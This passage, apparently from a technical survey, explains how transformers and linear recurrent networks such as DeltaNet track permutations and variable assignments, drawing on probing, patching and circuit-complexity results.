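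The pairing varied between models. One natural pairing is 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. The states in each pair differ by a swap of the first two objects, and a rotation leads from one pair to the next. A position in this prism therefore gives the number of rotations and whether a swap follows, the same two quantities that the constant-depth method for S3 gives. But the model finds them differently, because patching shows that it builds up the part other than parity by a scan.

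For S5, the states of a parity-associative model were again symmetrical between odd and even permutations, but three dimensions were not enough to separate all 120 states. The researchers saw four clusters, which corresponded to the position of object 1, with the fourth and fifth positions sharing a cluster.

### How a layer could multiply two permutations

A scan requires each layer to multiply pairs of permutations, and the patching results don't show how a layer does this. Other researchers have studied the problem in small networks that multiply only two elements of a group. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes an influential 2023 proposal by Chughtai and colleagues that such networks use the group's representations.

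A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. All representations can be built from basic ones, called irreducible representations. S3 has three. The first assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The second assigns the permutation's parity, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The third assigns two-by-two matrices that rotate or reflect a triangle. A network that multiplies such matrices can recover the combined permutation from the result.

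*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a different explanation of how a one-layer network multiplies permutations in S5 and S6. Early on, the researchers noticed that parts of the network responded mainly to particular irreducible representations. They later concluded that the network sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets of permutations that differ only by members of a smaller group. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that send object 1 to the same place form a coset. The paper warns that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until experiments have tested it thoroughly.

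The clusters that Li and colleagues found also look like cosets. Each pair in the S3 prism is a coset of a two-element subgroup, and the S5 clusters sort states by the position of object 1. This resemblance is suggestive, but it comes from looking at vectors late in the network. Moving a vector from one cluster to another and checking the next product would better test whether the layers multiply in this way.

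Theoretical work explains why networks might learn the parts of a group separately. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that two-layer networks trained from very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the group's elements. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses a similar two-layer network that sees every possible pair of elements during training. According to Marchetti and colleagues, shallow networks of this kind scale badly to long sequences because the width they need grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

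### What decides which mechanism appears

During training, associative models improved on parity and state together, while parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then learned the state. This two-stage order resembles the staged learning in the two-layer networks, since parity is one of the irreducible representations, but the theorem does not cover transformers like Pythia.

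The difference appeared early enough in training that Li and colleagues used it to classify most of their models. After 10,000 steps, roughly 7% of a full run, they compared the sequence length up to which each model got the parity right with the length up to which it got the state right. Their comparisons of architectures and training methods therefore rely on this quicker test rather than on a full set of probes and patches for every model.

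Which mechanism a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, while size had little effect. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative mechanism if they started from random weights. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode positions and whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel, and the experiments did not isolate which difference was responsible.

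Training on another task first could determine the mechanism:

| First task | Mechanism learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether the combined permutation is odd or even | Parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise become associative |
| Predicting the next token in artificial documents, each with its own mix of frequent permutations | Associative, in models that started from random weights |
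| Predicting the next token in random sequences of permutations | No change in the proportions |

The first result is easy to understand, because a model that already computes parity can build on it. The effect of the artificial documents is harder to explain. Predicting them involves learning which permutations tend to occur together, but does not require composing them. The random sequences show that practice with next-token prediction alone is not enough. The effect was not specific to one set of documents, since a second set with different frequencies also led to associative models.

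Li and colleagues also produced parity-associative models by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged parity to be linearly readable from an early layer. Models usually handled longer sequences better if that layer also had to preserve the original permutation. This suggests that a model can lose information it needs for the scan if it reduces its input to parity too early.

Gradually increasing the sequence length during training did not favour either mechanism. In five runs with sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and 100 permutations, two models learned the associative mechanism and three learned the parity-associative one. All five performed perfectly after training on 25 permutations. At the next stage, the associative models could extend what they had learned to 50, but the parity-associative models could not.

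In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li, the paper's lead author, attributes the weakness to heuristics that models pick up early in training and then build into their mechanisms. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in two-layer transformers trained to sort sequences of one fixed length. Depending on their starting weights, the networks either sorted without using the second attention layer and failed on longer sequences, or used both layers and sorted longer sequences perfectly. But when the task was to find the smallest item, the solution that used both layers did worse on longer sequences.

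### Why models fail soon after the training length

If each layer doubled the length covered, 12 layers would be enough for 2^12, or 4,096, permutations. The trained models were accurate only up to about the training length of 100, and then accuracy fell steeply.

Li and colleagues defined the cutoff as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%, and measured it separately for the state and for the parity. The two cutoffs were the same in associative models, but the parity cutoff was much longer in parity-associative models. At lengths between the two cutoffs, parity-associative models could still track whether the permutation was odd or even, but not which permutation it was. Associative models generally handled longer sequences better, but they also failed at lengths well below 4,096.

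The training task explains part of this gap. Sequences of 100 permutations need seven doublings, the last of which looks back 64 positions. No training example requires an eighth layer that looks back 128 positions. Each layer has its own weights, so the model can't simply reuse the seventh layer's rule in the eighth. Even a model that learned a perfect scan from these sequences might therefore fail beyond 128 permutations, despite having five more layers.

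*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* measures how much of what transformers learn at one sequence length they reuse at others. The paper divides the total number of examples needed to train a separate model for each length by the number needed to train one model on all lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that learning one length helps with the others. For addition modulo 5, transformers scored about 1 or lower in every training format, and as low as 0.28 when the model wrote out the intermediate sums. At 0.28, training one model on a mixture of lengths took more than three times as many examples as training all the separate models. Across the architectures tested, the cases with a high ratio were also the ones where the model succeeded on sequences longer than those in training.

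He and colleagues trained small transformers of different depths on A5, the even permutations of five objects, and gave them the correct state at every position during training. They then measured each network's reach, or how far into a sequence its answers stayed correct.

| Layers | Permutations tracked by the trained network | Permutations covered by doubling once per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
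| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

The figure for eight layers may be too low, because the longest sequences had only 128 permutations. The two-layer and four-layer networks handled longer sequences than strict doubling allows, so at least some of their layers must have combined more than two stretches. A trained network's reach can therefore grow quickly with depth without following the doubling rule exactly. In this experiment, He and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the networks used a scan.

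Reach also depends on how the network was trained. A 12-layer network would have a reach of only about 55 permutations, and an eight-layer network about 31, according to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own A5 networks. They trained on sequences up to about ten times as long as the fixed length Li and colleagues used. Training on a wide range of lengths may make a network less accurate at moderate ones, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

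Transformers also seem to need help learning the intermediate steps. In the "Induction Bias" experiments, a six-layer transformer trained only on final answers learned parity for ten-bit sequences but not for twenty-bit ones. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for a related task, composing k functions. If the training examples contain only final answers, the number needed grows exponentially with k for a broad class of learning methods with limited computing time. If training begins with single steps and doubles the number of steps at each stage, a transformer with about log₂ k layers can learn from a polynomial number of examples. Li and colleagues provided some of this help by training models to predict the state at every position, since the early positions are easy examples of the same task.

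### From permutation tokens to English

Li and colleagues stress that the patterns in the probes and patches are necessary but not sufficient signs of each method. A model that uses an associative scan should produce them, but a model that uses another method might too. For example, a network that combined three neighbouring stretches per layer would also show exponential growth, but at a faster rate. The results rule out a purely sequential method and a purely parallel one more firmly than they establish the model's exact procedure.

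In the first version of their paper, the researchers left open whether the same mechanisms appear in natural language. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, includes a small test. The researchers wrote S3 permutations as English instructions, such as swapping positions 2 and 3 or moving the last item to the front. They then trained two versions of Pythia-160M, one pretrained and one starting from random weights, to give the final order after the last full stop.

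Both models again showed an associative pattern. The pretrained one computed parity early, like a parity-associative model, while in the other the parity and the state became readable at similar rates. This reverses the tendency seen with single-token permutations, where pretrained Pythia models were usually associative. Since the order of the data alone can change the mechanism, two models are too few to show that English caused the reversal. The patches were also less precise than before, because a swap took five tokens and a rotation seven, so a patch could cover different numbers of instructions in the two sequences.

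The pretrained model computed the state in earlier layers than the model without pretraining. Li and colleagues suspect that it drew on its knowledge of English and perhaps on an existing ability to track state. Both models had been trained on this exact task, with a small set of fixed sentences. According to MIT, the researchers expected similar results from fine-tuning larger models, because size had made little difference, and planned to study how models without fine-tuning handle tasks such as following code and stories. Tang and colleagues found a different mechanism in pretrained models that answer questions about boxes. These models gather the relevant information at the last token, after processing the question.

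## Recurrent and state-space models that follow swaps

A recurrent network carries a memory from token to token, so it should be able to apply each swap as it arrives, however long the text is. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent in this sense, but Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that common forms of these models fall under the same TC0 limit as transformers. Whether a recurrent network can follow swaps depends on the matrices it uses to update its memory.

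### Why a memory is not enough

In a linear recurrent network, each token multiplies the memory H by a matrix A and then adds B. If the memory starts at zero, its content after three tokens is

H(3) = A₃A₂B₁ + A₃B₂ + B₃.

Each token's contribution is multiplied by the matrices of all later tokens. A threshold circuit can add these contributions in constant depth, so the remaining question is whether it can also compute the long matrix products.

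Two common designs make these products easy to compute. In a model called S4 (unrelated to the permutation group S4), A is the same for every token. The product of a thousand matrices is then A¹⁰⁰⁰, and threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix in constant depth. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so each entry of the memory has its own multiplier. A product of diagonal matrices requires only separate products of ordinary numbers, which also take constant depth. Swaps move values and their order matters, but diagonal matrices cannot move a value from one entry to another, and their product is the same in any order.

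In 2024 experiments, Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers each type of network needed to exceed 90% accuracy on three 60-element groups: addition modulo 60, A5, and a solvable group in which order matters. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences of A5, as the theorem predicts. They also needed more for longer sequences of the solvable group, which a constant-depth circuit can handle, so part of their difficulty may lie in learning. The state-space models never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer.

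Merrill and colleagues proposed two fixes. One applies a nonlinear function to the memory at every step, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network. The other keeps the update linear but uses a full matrix, determined by the current token, instead of a diagonal one. A single layer with the second fix learned all three groups at every length tested.

The linear repair has an advantage in training because two linear updates combine into one:

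A₂(A₁H + B₁) + B₂ = (A₂A₁)H + (A₂B₁ + B₂).

The network can therefore process a text with an associative scan instead of one token at a time. A nonlinear function between the two updates would prevent this. However, for a memory with 128 rows, the network would have to compute 16,384 numbers from each token to fill a full matrix, compared with 128 for a diagonal one.

### A cheap matrix that swaps two values

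DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses matrices that are neither diagonal nor full. Its update is

A = I − βkkᵀ and B = βkvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1, v is another vector and β is a number. The network computes k, v and β from the current token. The original purpose was to overwrite stored information, with k as the address and v as the new content. After the update, the content at address k is (1 − β) times the old content plus β times v. A β of 0 keeps the old content and a β of 1 replaces it, so the designers limited β to the range from 0 to 1.

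A swap needs a larger β. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate this with a memory that holds two values. Let v be zero and let k = (1, −1)/√2. Then, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

kkᵀ = [½, −½; −½, ½].

The table shows what happens to a memory that holds 3 and 7.

| β | I − βkkᵀ | Memory afterwards | First value minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 3, 7 | −4 |
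| ½ | [¾, ¼; ¼, ¾] | 4, 6 | −2 |
| 1 | [½, ½; ½, ½] | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 1; 1, 0] | 7, 3 | 4 |

With β = 2, the update swaps the two values, and repeating it swaps them back. With β = 1, both values become their average. A memory holding 4 and 6 would end up as 5 and 5, as would one holding 3 and 7, so later parts of the network can't recover the original values from this memory.

The update leaves the sum of the two values unchanged and multiplies their difference by 1 − β. This factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix, the amount by which the matrix scales vectors in a particular direction. If β stays between 0 and 1, so does the eigenvalue, and the difference can shrink but not change sign. A swap changes its sign, so it requires an eigenvalue of −1. The same method works in a larger memory. To swap a and c among five variables, the network can use k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, which leaves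 b, d and e unchanged.

### What negative eigenvalues allow

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) doubled the range of β in DeltaNet and made a similar change to Mamba. Both changes extend the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They add no computation, and because no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, repeated updates cannot make old memory contents grow without limit.

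They first proved that a linear recurrent network with fixed precision cannot compute parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. If a light switch flips at every token, such a network applies the same matrix each time, so its memory either settles or keeps growing in one direction. After enough tokens, rounding makes odd and even counts indistinguishable. With a multiplier of −1, the network can replace h by 1 − h at each flip, so its memory alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This limit is separate from the one in circuit theory, because parity belongs to TC0 and the circuit theorem allows precision to grow with the length of the text, which would be enough to keep a running count.

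The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the extended range raised Mamba's best score from 0 to 1 and DeltaNet's from 0.02 to 1.

Mamba's matrices remain diagonal even with negative eigenvalues, and Grazzi and colleagues proved that real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo 3 with fixed precision. Negative eigenvalues help DeltaNet more, because one of its matrices can then perform a swap. A single layer can therefore track any number of objects through any sequence of swaps, provided each swap takes one token. A permutation that moves k objects can require k − 1 swaps, so an element of S5 can require four matrices. With enough matrices per token and enough layers, such networks can simulate every finite automaton, though the number of layers in the proof can grow exponentially with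 the number of states.

The results on S5 followed this pattern. When the input contained only swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When each token could be any of the 120 permutations, no model got a whole sequence right even at length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens helped the five-layer DeltaNet with the extended range, which then stayed accurate for about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in every version of the task.

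### Several matrices per token

If one matrix performs one swap, a network that applies several matrices per token should handle larger permutations directly. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, built such a network. With two matrices, its update is

A = (I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ).

Each factor has its own k and β. If the two vectors were the same, the product would reduce to a single matrix of the old form. With different vectors, a token can swap a with b and then b with c, which rotates three values. Running time grows in proportion to the number of factors, so this number sets the compromise between DeltaNet and a full matrix.

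One-layer networks were trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested on up to 512. They needed two factors for S3 and four for S5, as the swap-counting rule predicts. They needed only two for the permutations of four objects and for the group A5, although the rule suggests three and four. Two are enough because the 24 permutations of four objects combine like the rotations of a cube, and the 60 in A5 like those of a dodecahedron. Any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections, and a DeltaNet matrix with β = 2 is a reflection.

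One trained network apparently learned this solution. A single head set both values of β close to 2 for all 24 permutations of four objects. Three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in that head's k vectors, as expected if the head represented rotations of a solid object.

Adding layers to DeltaNet helped less than adding factors. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers of DeltaNet can solve S3, but the two-layer networks they trained did poorly, and reliable results required three layers. Even five layers were not enough for permutations of four objects. S5 has remained difficult for later designs. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares several recurrent models on sequences of 512 permutations after training on sequences of 128. Separate controls for erasing and writing made the reflections easier to learn, but every model had low accuracy on S5.

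### Swaps written as a Python session

In these experiments, the training data usually gives the correct state at every position, which ordinary text rarely does. In their 2026 study of code, Siems and colleagues trained models to predict the next token in Python sessions, where occasional print statements revealed only parts of the state.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open transformer from Alibaba already trained on ordinary text. Each session had 64 commands on five variables. With simple swaps, accuracy fell quickly as the gap between printed values grew from one command to four. With arbitrary permutations, the model did not learn the task.

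Next they trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer, a DeltaNet with the original eigenvalue range and a DeltaNet with the extended range. Training used arbitrary permutations and became harder in four stages, from 8 commands with a print after each one to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. The test used 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth. Over five training runs with different random seeds, only the extended DeltaNet learned to track the state reliably. The two DeltaNets differ only in the range of β, so comparing them links the success to negative eigenvalues more directly than comparing the extended DeltaNet with the transformer.

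DeltaNet, with one matrix per token, could follow arbitrary permutations here, although it had failed on them in the earlier S5 experiments. The format probably helped, because a permutation written as a line of Python takes several tokens and the network can spread the necessary swaps over them, as it did when each permutation took four tokens.

To find which part of the network did the tracking, the researchers then recorded β in every head while the extended DeltaNet read a session of 512 commands. Only head 3 in layer 12 consistently set β to 2. Its k vectors also varied in far fewer directions than those of any other head, which fits with the head using them to pick out a few variables.

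To test this, they gradually reduced the range of β in one head of layer 12 at a time, until its eigenvalues could no longer be negative. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this to head 3 and did not change for any other head. The network therefore needs head 3's negative eigenvalues to track the state. The intervention covered only the heads in layer 12, so it reveals little about how other layers read the commands or turn the tracked state into an answer.

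### When the model cannot see every update

Real programs often hide some of their updates. For example, a reader who sees only the code "if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a" cannot know whether the swap happened. The same uncertainty arises when a program depends on outside data, or when a model skips over a long loop or has to infer a program's input from its output. In such cases, a model can at best keep a probability for each possible state.

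Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent networks have trouble tracking state when some swaps are hidden, even if they can follow visible swaps perfectly. When a print statement rules out some states, the network must rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. This requires dividing by a number that depends on the memory, which a linear update cannot do. The network can delay the division until it produces an answer, but meanwhile the numbers in its memory shrink.

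For example, let a, b and c start with 1, 2 and 3. The program swaps b and c with probability ½ and then prints b, which still holds 2, so c must still hold 3. A linear network can set the entry for "b holds 2" back to 1, because the print statement gives that fact directly. The entry for "c holds 3" stays at ½, because that fact follows only by elimination. If the same two lines repeat with the same result, this entry halves each time. It is about one millionth after 20 repetitions and eventually rounds to zero.

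This network stores a separate probability for each pairing of a variable and a value, so five variables require 25 numbers. The problem disappears if the program occasionally prints every variable. A network could instead store one probability for each of the 120 arrangements, but its numbers would shrink whenever printing only some of the variables ruled out an arrangement. A printed value does not determine which arrangements should regain probability, because that depends on what happened earlier.

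These examples show that two natural representations fail, but they don't rule out every linear network. In principle, a network could round the probabilities and treat each combination as a separate state of a finite automaton, but ten variables and ten levels of probability would require about 10⁸¹ states.

### Other ways to update the memory

Products of reflections are one way to move values around with little computation. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) describes another, which uses the update matrix A = PD, where D is diagonal and each column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the memory has one entry for each possible state, P moves the value in each entry to the entry for the next state. P can perform any permutation in one step, and it can also map two states to the same next state, which allows irreversible updates such as ordinary assignments.

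The product of two matrices of this form has the same form, so an associative scan still takes little compute. Training is harder because the position of each 1 is a discrete choice, and ordinary training adjusts numbers by small amounts. According to *M²RNN* (2026), the structured sparse approach uses approximate gradients to deal with this. *Yggdrasil* (2026) also uses selection: each layer picks one update from a stored collection, using the output of the layer below as the address. Such a network can simulate every finite automaton.

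*M²RNN* returns to Merrill and colleagues' first repair, a nonlinear recurrence, and uses a matrix as its memory. A nonlinear update can rescale probabilities at every step, so it could avoid the shrinking numbers in the example above. But the simple rule for combining two updates doesn't apply to nonlinear updates, so researchers have had to develop other ways to train such networks in parallel.

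### Repeating layers instead of carrying a memory

The word "recurrent" can also describe a transformer that applies the same layers several times, like the one Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*. Their model reads all the swaps at once, runs a block of layers over the whole sequence, and feeds the result back into the same block together with the original input. It has no memory that passes from one token to the next. The block runs as many times as there are swaps, so the computation gets deeper as the problem gets longer, and the limit on fixed-depth transformers doesn't apply.

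In the task, five people swap coloured balls. The models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with feedback only on the final arrangement. The table gives the share of longer sequences for which each model got all five balls right, averaged over three training runs. "Wider" models have vectors with 256 entries instead of 128.

| Model | Input | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
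| Repeated block of one layer | one token per swap, no position numbers | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Repeated block of one layer | one token per swap, position numbers | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeated block of one layer | sentences, position numbers | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeated block of four wider layers | one token per swap, no position numbers | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary transformer, seven layers | one token per swap, no position numbers | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% or less |

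The seven-layer transformer used about as much computation in training as the repeated one-layer block, and both got every new sequence of 2 to 10 swaps right. Repeating the block therefore helped on longer sequences, but the input format mattered at least as much. The model did best when each swap was a single token and the input had no explicit position numbers. Fixed position numbers probably hurt because every swap after the tenth occupied a position the model had never used for swaps in training. Numbers that repeated every two swaps avoided most of the harm. With a block of six layers, they gave the best average results, while numbers that repeated every five swaps did much worse than no numbers.

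A larger block also extended the range, whereas a larger ordinary transformer still scored 0% on 20 to 40 swaps. More repetitions helped up to a point. In one model, running the block 25% more times than there were swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20% to 29%, but three times as many repetitions gave only 24%. If each repetition just applied the next swap, extra ones should have had no effect, so the model seems to refine a whole answer gradually.

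None of these changes helped on 40 to 80 swaps, where the models placed individual balls correctly about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The extended DeltaNet did handle sequences longer than those it trained on, but it had trained on longer sequences than these models had and received feedback along the way. The two studies therefore can't show that a memory carried between tokens generalises better. It might do so because a token-by-token network processes each swap as it arrives, while a repeated block must find the relevant swaps in an ever longer sequence.

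### Does this help with ordinary language?

Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. With the extended range, the models predicted code and mathematics better than the originals did, and trivia questions slightly worse. One would expect this pattern if the models had gained an ability to track state. But the larger model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 53.1 to 52.4. A Mamba model with the extended range did worse than the original on all three kinds of text.

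DeltaProduct had higher average benchmark scores than DeltaNet, and its predictions stayed accurate on texts much longer than those in training. Siems and colleagues suggest that several updates per token let the network clear old information from its memory faster, so better tracking may not explain these gains. The extra updates also add parameters, and when the researchers gave DeltaNet more heads to compensate, DeltaProduct's advantage in predicting text was modest.

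Recurrent networks also have a fixed-size memory, which cannot hold every detail of a long text. Attention can look details up directly. Merrill, Li and colleagues combined recurrence and attention in Olmo Hybrid and first tested the design on small code-like tasks. In one task, five variables hold positions in a long list of bits, the program shuffles the variables' values, and the model has to give the bit at the position that variable `a` now holds. A transformer struggled with the shuffling and a recurrent network struggled with the list, but a hybrid remained almost perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy at the greatest length fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

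Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters on up to 6 trillion tokens. Three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet with the extended eigenvalue range. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that can also fade its whole memory. The hybrid matched the score of Olmo 3, a similar transformer, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9.

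Results on code, where state tracking should matter most, were less impressive. After the main phase of training, the hybrid scored 17.1 on code and the transformer 19.6. After a further phase on selected data, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1, but the two were almost equal on a separate programming test that the developers had held out. The large comparison also replaces whole attention layers, so it cannot separate the effect of negative eigenvalues from the other effects of recurrence. Three other large hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative without the extended range, and such a layer cannot swap two values in its memory with a single update.

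## A transformer trained to follow chains of variable assignments

Programs often copy a value from one variable to another with an assignment such as q = b. If b got its value from a third variable, finding the value of q means following a chain of assignments until it reaches a number. Computer scientists call this dereferencing, and each step is a hop. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on this task alone and used activation patching to trace how the number moves through it. For most programs, the trained model passes the number forward from each assignment to the next, but it also still uses a shortcut it learned early in training.

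### Programs with distractor chains

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or an earlier variable to one of the 26 letters, and the last asks for the value of one variable. This shortened program has the same form:

```
d = 2
e = d
b = 8
q = b
f = q
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, which is three hops from z (z to q, q to b, and b to 8). The other lines are distractors. d and e form a separate chain, while f branches off the correct chain at q.

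Each line in Wu and colleagues' programs had a 30% chance of assigning a digit to a variable. Otherwise it assigned an earlier variable, chosen with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a variable three hops from its number was 27 times as likely to be chosen as a variable one hop away. This gave most programs several long chains, so the model couldn't succeed by picking the value of the longest one. Queries of one, two, three and four hops were equally common. The sample program in the paper never gives a variable a second value, so the task seems to test following references more than overwriting old values.

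The model has 12 layers with eight attention heads each, vectors with 512 entries, and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained from random weights on 450,000 programs, with 15 passes through the full set. It answered correctly on more than 99.9% of 49,000 new programs.

### Three phases of training

Accuracy rose in two jumps, with long plateaus before and between them.

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
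|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | answers with a digit, but rarely the right one |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | often gives the number on the first or second line |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | rises to over 99% | follows chains |

The guesses in the second phase work because of how the programs are built. The first line always contains a number, since there is no earlier variable to copy, and long chains tend to start near the top. In this phase the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. Accuracy on one-hop queries improved more slowly because their answers can be on any line.

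Training runs with five other random seeds went through the same three phases. In a further run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data. The model did about as well on programs that contained those combinations, so it had not just memorised pairs such as b and 8.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, suggest why chain following might come late. The training signal for attending to a token is proportional to the attention the token already gets, so a head that puts nearly all its attention on the wrong tokens gets almost no signal towards the right one. In a small transformer they trained on assignments and additions, attention first settled on symbols such as the equals sign, and accuracy rose quickly once the variables got more attention than the symbols. The same argument could apply to Wu and colleagues' model, although the main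 competitor there was the number on the first line.

### Passing the number forward

The model could find the value of z in two simple ways. It could start from the query and follow the assignments backwards, from z to q, then to b, then to 8. It could also pass the number forwards, so that the line q = b already holds 8 when that value is needed at the line z = q.

Patching can distinguish these methods. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied one internal vector at a time from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If the model follows pointers backwards, the number stays where it is until the last hop. Patching the b in q = b should then have no effect, because changing 8 to 3 doesn't alter which variable q refers to. If the model passes the number forwards, the same patch should change the answer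 to 3.

The patches mostly supported forward passing. Across the test programs, the number mattered at successive links of the chain in successive layers. For the example, this gives the following route:

| Token | Layers where the number matters most |
|---|---|
| 8 in b = 8 | 6 |
| b in q = b | 7 and 8 |
| q in z = q | 8 and 9 |
| z in the query | 10 |
| the colon, where the model answers | 11 |

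To find the heads responsible, Wu and colleagues patched one head at a time, using only programs whose answer was below the second line. Head 5 in layer 6 (6.5) was mainly responsible for the first hop, with some contribution from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carried out the second and third hops, and 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved the number to the colon. Head 8.3 contributed to both the second and third hops, which suggests that the links of the chain store the number in a similar form.

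With forward passing, the model computes values it may never need. Information in this transformer flows only from left to right, so what the model computes at the assignment tokens can't depend on which variable is queried in the last line. If the model finds the value of z before it reaches the query, it presumably finds the values of e and f too.

### Names as addresses

At the b in q = b, the model has to find the line b = 8 to retrieve the right number. This would be easy if the vector for the token 8 also contained the name b. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues took the vectors of right-hand tokens before layer 6 and reduced them to 256 components. They then trained one sparse linear classifier to identify the number and another to identify the name on the left of the line. The classifiers selected 10 components for numbers and 26 for names.

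The researchers swapped only these components between pairs of programs. The swap had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names, so the model uses both kinds of information. The vector at the token 8 works like a memory cell, with b as its address and 8 as its content. A later token that mentions b can match the address and copy the content. (Pretrained language models also use ordering IDs, internal markers of the order in which entities appear.)

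*Assign and Add* (2026) examines a smaller transformer with a similar arrangement, which looks up two directly assigned variables and adds their values. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable just before it, so the number's position also holds that variable's name. In the second, each variable in the sum attends to the number whose position holds the same name. Researchers call this pair of steps an induction head. It finds the previous occurrence of a token and retrieves what came after it.

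The whole state was much harder to read than the individual links. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the line breaks to read every variable's current value. Even at the best layer, the probes recovered only 30.87% of the assigned values and the complete state in 8.90% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model tracks only the information it needs for dereferencing. But until the query, the model has no information about which variable it will need. The probes may instead have failed because the state is spread over the program, with each variable's value stored at its own assignment.

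### The shortcut that survives

When the answer is on line 1, the finished model usually moves the number straight to the colon in the first layers instead of passing it along the chain. From the second phase to the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. The similar shortcut for line 2 faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its chain-following mechanism on top of the first-line shortcut and overrides the shortcut when necessary.

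The researchers tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. Test programs of the same length as the training programs could not have revealed this drop, so the 99.9% score reflects both a general method and one that works only near the training length. First-line answers can't have been rare, since the two shortcuts alone brought the model to 56% accuracy.

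The model may treat the first line's number as a default and replace it whenever a chain leads to a different line. The experiments don't show how it selects between the two numbers. They are evidence of a systematic mechanism for chains that start lower in the program, but not for every program the model answers correctly.

Even for those chains, two results don't fit a simple account of one hop per layer. In four-hop programs, patching single tokens had little or no effect beyond the second assignment, so the evidence for the route is clearest for shorter chains. The model also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not on the first two lines, although it had trained on chains of at most four. Passing a number along 13 assignments takes 12 transfers, and moving it to the colon takes at least one more, but the model has only 12 layers.

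Perhaps some layers cover more than one hop. The longest chains may also be easier than their length suggests. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, only three lines were outside a 13-hop chain, and one of those was the first line. The program would then contain at most four numbers, so a model that tracked part of the chain could often guess the rest.

### Pointer doubling

A network can cover many hops in few layers by pointer doubling. Each variable starts with a pointer to the right-hand side of its assignment. In each round, the network replaces every pointer with the one stored at the position it points to. This doubles the number of hops each pointer covers, so k hops take about log₂ k rounds. The method resembles the associative scan for permutations, but it jumps along references instead of combining neighbouring stretches of text.

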